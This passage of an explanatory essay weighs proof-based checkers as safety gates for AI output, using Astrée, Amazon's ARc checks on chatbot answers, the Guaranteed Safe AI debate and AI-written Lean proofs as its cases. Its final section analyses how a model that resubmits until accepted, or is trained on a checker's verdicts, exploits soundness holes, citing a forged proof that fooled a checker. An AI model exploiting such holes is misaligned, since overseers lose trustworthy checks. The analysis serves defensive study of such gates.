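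But if something blocks the drain, the original gate still accepts u = 0.15, and the tank can overflow. The drain's range is an assumption, like the sensor ranges that Airbus engineers gave Astrée. Years of records help with tuning, because the gate should probably accept every past command that caused no trouble. They help less with the assumptions, because a drain that has never blocked may still block later.

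### Amazon's translation of text into logic

Free text has no built-in specification and no narrow family, so somebody has to supply both. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a service called *Automated Reasoning checks* (ARc) that attempts this. A company uploads a policy, such as its refund rules, and the service checks a chatbot's answers against it. AWS wrote in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) that such tools "definitively verify compliance" with the policy, and in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) it promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees".

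The method appears in a paper by its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which experts can review and correct. For each answer, three language models then separately translate the text into a premise P and a claim C that use those variables. With M for the policy's rules, a solver chooses between four main verdicts:

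- **Valid:** C is true in every situation that satisfies M and P.
- **Invalid:** C is false in every such situation.
- **Satisfiable:** C is true in some of these situations and false in others.
- **Impossible:** no situation satisfies both M and P.

By default, ARc gives none of these verdicts unless all three translations agree.

In one example, a park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay $10 for using a discount, and a 10% tax is added. Visitors may cover up to half the price with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot wrongly answers no. Without credits, the visit costs $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the price before tax rises to $38.125, but the senior can pay $15 of it with credits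 that cost $9 and the remaining $23.125 in cash. That makes $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is just enough. ARc found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

An and colleagues also tested ARc three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, using policy translations that no expert had reviewed. The table also includes some of the other methods they tried. LINC is an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

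| Method | Correct answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% |

An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the first row, defined as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong acceptances. A checker that rejected everything would score 100%, and one that accepted everything would score 67%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstaining. ARc isn't sound in the sense used for Astrée, where the absence of an alarm is a proof, because it accepted 10 wrong answers. It also failed to accept 85% of the correct ones.

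Requiring three matching translations instead of one prevented 17 wrong acceptances but also prevented 148 correct ones. This differs from Astrée's tuning, which removed false alarms without letting errors through.

Several hours of expert review of an airline's refund policy raised the share of correct answers accepted from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of wrong answers accepted from two to none. The test had only 18 wrong answers, though, so a checker that accepts 15% of wrong answers on average would still accept none of them about one time in twenty.

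The review resembled the way Airbus engineers traced alarms. Under the first translation, a passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated got no refund, but a passenger whom the airline refused to board got one. ARc returned "impossible" for a passenger to whom both rules applied, which led the reviewers to an exception that the translation had missed.

### Why the guarantee stops at the translation

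The solver proves that C follows from M and P, but it can't prove that M means the same as the written policy, or that P and C mean the same as the chatbot's answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service's documentation, gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may return "valid". According to the same page, the service ignores text unrelated to the policy. It also only reports its findings, so a customer who wants to block answers has to build that separately.

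Comparing several models' translations catches mistakes that differ between the models, but not mistakes they share. Comparing only the solver's verdicts would catch even fewer, because a wrong translation can leave the verdict unchanged. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents Lean-verified checks for agents' tool calls, cites research on such translations.

The translator has to be reliable when it translates the statement to be proved, although supporters of formal checking reply that it doesn't. *Position* (2026) argues that the guarantee survives if a language model translates a proposal into Lean and a sound checker makes the decision, and that it becomes probabilistic only when a learned model is the judge. The paper's evidence is a system that proves 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark that supplies its problems as formal statements. The model therefore only has to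 write the proof, and the checker rejects a bad proof. In ARc, a model also translates the statement. If it translates a false sentence into a true formula, the solver will correctly prove the formula.

Proving a translator sound would require defining the exact set of situations in which each sentence is true, as γ does for an abstract description. Ordinary language often leaves this open. In the airline's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours, and An and colleagues couldn't tell whether this covers people who took the delayed flight. AWS advises customers that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit decisions that need human judgment. Better models will lower ARc's error rate, but that won't prove its translator sound.

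A company can avoid the problem wherever it doesn't need free text. If a chatbot fills in a form with the ticket type, the length of the delay and the refund offered, ordinary code can check the offer against the rules exactly. The form may still not match the customer's real situation.

### The dispute over proof-based gates

Some researchers want very capable AI systems to act on the world only through gates that check proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that an AI system's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people could require a safety proof for each action, even from a system whose reasoning nobody understands. This is the same arrangement as in proof-carrying code, with the AI system as the untrusted author of the proof.

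*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts: a *world model* of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a guarantee. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of effects. Such an overestimate satisfies the soundness condition F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)), with the world in place of the program. The language standard and the compiler define F for a C program, but F for the world can only be inferred from measurements and theories of varying quality.

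Andrew Dickson raised this objection in 2024, arguing that a proof covers a mathematical model, so its guarantee holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. One proposed use was a gate for machines that synthesize DNA. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require something like a simulation of a human body, but a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the body's starting state and confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

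Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Dickson's essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds points out that much of human biology is still unknown. Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes using AI to build verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other AI safety work.

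The supporters have two good replies. Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson says the framework promises zero failures, although its specifications may allow a stated probability of harm. This makes the goal less extreme, but it still requires a model, because an upper limit on a probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' method for agents likewise depends on the error rates that users supply.

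The other reply is to change the specification. A gate for DNA synthesis needn't predict harm if a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the gate blocks everything else. The specification is then a list, which the gate can check exactly. The gate would falsely reject harmless new sequences, and researchers would have to apply to the board, which is probably acceptable in a laboratory.

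No such list is available for conversation. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anybody would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A trivial one assumes that any text can make any reader do anything, but a gate that uses it rejects every text. To accept some texts, the gate would need a model that rules out some reactions with certainty, and psychology has no such model. The critic also asks what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems did only tasks that people can formally verify.

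In another comment there, a reader who considers most of the program premature defends the part about securing software. Later results support that judgment. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Software is the best case for a proof-based gate because it has an exact F. No comparable result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can also model social systems precisely.

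### Cheaper proofs

The expert work behind a tuned analyzer is coming to require less human labor. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how, in September 2026, dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents later proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long and no researcher directing them. These agents had a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

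In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's agents, directed by its engineers and mathematicians, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

Verasco, the analyzer with a machine-checked soundness proof, has no equivalent of Astrée's ellipsoid domain. Anyone who added one would have to prove it sound. If agents can write such proofs quickly, designers can make an analyzer more precise without giving up its machine-checked proof.

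Users could also depend less on the supplier. When the SYNC macro caused false alarms at Airbus, the engineers had to wait for Astrée's developers to send a new version. In future, they might give an agent the alarm and ask for a new rule with a proof that it is sound. They wouldn't have to trust the agent, because the proof assistant would reject a faulty proof. Keel already accepts new rules this way. Proving the soundness of an ellipsoid domain that allows for rounding would be harder, but it seems much easier than proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

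The proof must still establish the right statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. For a C analyzer, the statement includes a definition of C, and an agent could reuse the one that Verasco and the CompCert compiler share. An airline's refund policy has no reference version in logic against which to check a formal statement of it.

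Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but ARc's trouble with translation fits their account. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't feel much more confident in a system just because someone has verified it.

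Making proofs easier to produce may help with specifications indirectly. Axiom's translation of the published classification into Lean exposed 34 noteworthy deviations that needed resolving, and many small errors. Translating a policy can also expose contradictions, as it did with the rules on refused boarding. A person then has to decide which rule the company meant, and easier proofs don't help with that decision.

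### Authors that resubmit until accepted

The code generator at Airbus did not change its output in response to Astrée's verdicts. If one of Astrée's rules had been unsound, Astrée would have missed an error only if a program happened to contain one where that rule applied. A model that resubmits programs until the checker accepts one is far more likely to produce such a program.

Suppose that each attempt has probability r of being correct and accepted, and probability h of being wrong and accepted because of a soundness hole. The checker rejects all other attempts. If attempts are independent and the author continues until one passes, the accepted output is wrong with probability

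h/(r + h).

If h is one in a thousand, about 0.2% of accepted outputs are wrong on an easy task with r = 0.5, and 9% are wrong on a hard task with r = 0.01. So when a checker accepts some wrong outputs, false rejections waste time and also raise the share of wrong outputs among those that pass, because they lower r and leave h unchanged.

ARc's results fit this formula. On one attempt, r was 10% and h was 0.6%, which gives the 99.4% figure. A chatbot that kept drawing new answers from the same mixture until ARc accepted one would deliver a wrong answer 5.6% of the time.

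The risk is greatest when no correct answer exists, because r is then 0 and only a wrong answer can pass. ARc accepted 1.8% of the wrong answers in the test, so the chance of at least one passing in ten independent attempts would be about 17%. An and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 questions that the source documents don't answer, letting a language model revise each answer up to ten times using the checker's feedback. ARc accepted an answer to one question. A panel of three language-model judges accepted answers to nine, and three other model-based judges accepted answers to all 14. The sample is tiny, but the differences are large and favor the strict checker.

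On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with feedback also raised ARc's acceptance rate from 9% to 46%. An and colleagues don't report how many of the newly accepted answers were correct, so some may be wrong answers that passed because of a gap in the translation.

A checker's errors are a greater risk when attempts are not independent. Cai and colleagues' forged proof, for example, fooled BCF's checker on every formula, so an author who found such a hole once could use it every time. Training a model on a checker's verdicts would reward it for exploiting the hole. A low error rate measured on ordinary outputs gives little protection against this, because a hole that those outputs almost never reach hardly affects the measured rate.

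Every rule added to reduce false rejections can make the checker unsound. For checks on code and tool calls, the best protection is to require a machine-checked soundness proof with each new rule, which agents can now help write. For checks on text, where no such proof is possible, an operator can limit the number of attempts and send accepted answers to a second, differently built checker, without ever showing its verdicts to the author.
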